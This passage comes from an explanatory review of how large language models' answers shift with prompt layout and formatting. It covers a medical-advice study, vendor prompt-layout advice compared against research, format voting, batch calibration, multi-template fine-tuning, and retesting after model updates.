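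MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, that figure is the rate at which recommendations changed in either direction. The rate at which they changed towards self-management rose by 4.6 points on average.

The drop in diagnostic accuracy is harder to explain. All seven changes in that test, from swapped genders to exclamation marks, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every setting. As with GPT-5 in *Brittlebench*, such similar losses from such different edits could have a shared cause elsewhere in the experiment. In the first test, overall accuracy did not change, and the harm appeared only when Gourabathina and colleagues looked at errors that reduced care. That test also has a weakness, because it relied on a small model, Llama-3-8B, to identify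 what each reply recommended.

Human clinicians may be less affected by these changes than models are. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the same changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) lets researchers compare the treatment choices of clinicians and models when a case changes in gender, style or format. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so its figures don't estimate how a current medical system would do, but they are a reason to test one on messy messages.

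### The companies' advice and the evidence for it

Little of the official advice on layout comes with measurements, but studies by others are relevant to much of it. The sample template in Google Cloud's guide puts each part of the prompt in its own tags, in the order objective, instructions, constraints, context, output format, examples and a recap of the main points. The guide gives no test results for the template. It says there is "no right or wrong way to design a prompt" and tells developers to try different orders.

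| Advice | Company | Evidence from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the parts with labels and delimiters | Google | Small and inconsistent effects in zero-shot tests with identical content |
| Put long documents above the question | Anthropic | Large gains for models that answer immediately, small ones with reasoning, but the tests used short passages |
| Put reference material near the end | OpenAI | The stated reason is that it changes with each request, not that accuracy improves |
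| Repeat the key points at the end | Google | No direct test, though repeating the whole prompt helped models that answered immediately |
| Remove irrelevant instructions | Google | Unneeded skill files slightly lowered coding agents' average scores |
| Remove emotional appeals | Google | Small losses for two commercial models in *Brittlebench* |
| Don't scatter instructions that depend on each other | Google | Little direct evidence, and older tests of shuffled text disagree |

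The advice on long documents has the best support, though the passages Ok and Lee used were far shorter than the documents it concerns. Tags alone rarely make a clear prompt more accurate, but the advice on delimiters is easy to follow and makes sense when a prompt contains customer text that the model could mistake for an instruction.

Google Cloud also advises developers who use a model's thinking mode to try leaving out step-by-step instructions, because the model's own reasoning may work better. This concerns content, not layout, but it shows that advice written for one generation of models can become outdated.

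### Voting over layouts and correcting for bias

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies under the same conditions. They tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks from the collection that Sclar and colleagues used, with ten formats that varied in separators, spacing, casing and option labels. The baseline prompt had two worked examples, so the results may not apply to prompts without examples.

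| Method | Models whose spread fell significantly | Accuracy against the baseline | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all 8 | Almost none |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | One run per format |
| Fine-tuning on mixed formats | 1 of 8, with a rise on another | Much higher | Training data and a training run |

To average over formats, the developer puts the same question in $N$ formats $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and picks the label with the highest average probability:

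$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i).$$

*Mind Your Format* (2024) proposed averaging a model's predicted probabilities across several prompt formats as a baseline solution, and found that using five formats raised accuracy for every model. It also warned that a bad format could spoil the result when the set of formats is small, and Seleznyov and colleagues found that this happened. For example, suppose there are two labels, and three formats give the right one probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05. The average is 0.42, so averaging selects the wrong label, while a majority vote would select the right one by two to one.

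Voting also works with models whose probabilities are unavailable. On ten of the tasks, it reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, and raised accuracy by 0.1 points on both. The spread narrowed in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Unlike the voting in the document study, this method varies the format, so answers from the other formats can outvote an error that one format causes. But each extra format adds another full request, which is a lot for a reduction in spread of 1 or 2 points. Voting makes more sense for the few tasks on which the spread was 8 to 10 points, or for decisions where consistency matters more than the extra requests.

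Batch calibration corrects a model's bias towards particular labels. For a batch of $B$ items, it takes the log-probability of each label and subtracts that label's average over the batch:

$$\text{score}(y, x_i) = \log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_j).$$

If a layout raises the log-probability of "refund" by the same amount on every email, that amount appears in both terms and cancels out. *Batch Calibration* (2023), which introduced the method, found consistent gains with ten prompt templates, though a good template improved the results further.

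Calibration has two limits. It cannot remove effects that differ from email to email, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* attributes 54% of the variability in single answers to interactions between a prompt's phrasing and the example. It also assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that one label was correct 90% of the time, calibration's average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the uncorrected prompt at 2.7. If nearly all the shop's emails deserve a refund, calibration would treat this as bias and push some of them towards the wrong label.

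The same study seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, who attributed much of the measured sensitivity to log-likelihood scoring. For all eight models, accuracy varied more across formats when the model wrote its answer than when the program compared the probabilities of the options. Gemma-2-9B's standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. However, a written answer had to match the correct one exactly after some standardizing of the text, and no LLM judge checked the answers that didn't match. The two studies agree if the common problem is rigid scoring, which can affect either method.

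### Training on many layouts

Training could in principle remove a model's sensitivity to format, so that it wouldn't need correcting at every request. In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, fine-tuning on mixed formats raised accuracy because the models learned from labelled examples of the tasks, but it rarely made accuracy more consistent across formats. When the training data came from other tasks, accuracy fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for giving different answers in different formats lowered accuracy and widened the spread between formats.

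Sadrieh and Štefánik had more success with small models. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, using templates that differed in wording as well as structure. The best method used only one template in each batch of training examples. With this method, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.36 on its worst template, compared with 0.21 after training on a single template per dataset. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Gains were smaller for the models with 8 billion parameters, and several methods lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3.1-8B. After every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

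One reason is that different templates pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* calculated a separate update for each template and found that the updates went in conflicting directions for 57% to 64% of the parameters. Its method tries to resolve these conflicts by keeping only the updates that match the dominant direction. For example, if three templates produce updates of +3, +2 and −4 for one parameter, the updates nearly cancel out, averaging about +0.3. Dropping the −4 raises the average to +2.5.

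This nearly halved the variance of single answers in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. It did not raise accuracy as much as training on more templates. Both approaches require access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and providers of commercial models give users little control over how such training works.

### Searching for a layout and retesting it

Automatic search tries many layouts on labelled cases and keeps the best one. Sclar and colleagues' bandit method is one way to divide a limited number of requests efficiently among the layouts. Suppose the shop has 1,000 emails with known labels. It could test 20 layouts on 500 of them, which takes 10,000 requests if it tries every layout on every email. It should then compare the best layout with its current one on the other 500, because the highest of 20 scores is usually partly due to luck.

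The measured spread limits how much a search for a better layout can gain. GPT-4.1's average spread was 3.2 points, so a search could improve little on a typical layout, whereas the document services that failed on CSV had much to gain. Format routing is a search over four options, and its gain of 28.7 points came from avoiding one that worked badly. Many of the search methods reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* change the wording, for instance by replacing one word at a time, so their gains do not measure the benefit of a better layout. The developer also has to repeat the search for each new task.

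Changing the model is another reason to search again for the best layout. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-3.5's best markup was GPT-4's worst on two tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the best file format may shift when a provider updates its service. In a document workflow, a new file parser could also change which format works best, even if the model stayed the same.

To retest, a developer keeps a fixed set of labelled cases and stores the old system's decision on each. After an update, the developer runs the same cases through the new system in the current layout and a few alternatives. With 300 cases, five layouts and two runs of each, this takes 3,000 requests. The repeated runs show how much the decisions vary by chance.

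The test should compare individual answers as well as average accuracy. In Tran's early results on ARC-Challenge, swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's average accuracy but changed about 50 of each model's answers. These edits change words rather than layout, but layout edits can be compared the same way. Tran's tool can also reproduce 63 of its edits exactly, so a developer can send identical variants to the old and new systems. Any difference in their answers then comes from the systems or from chance.
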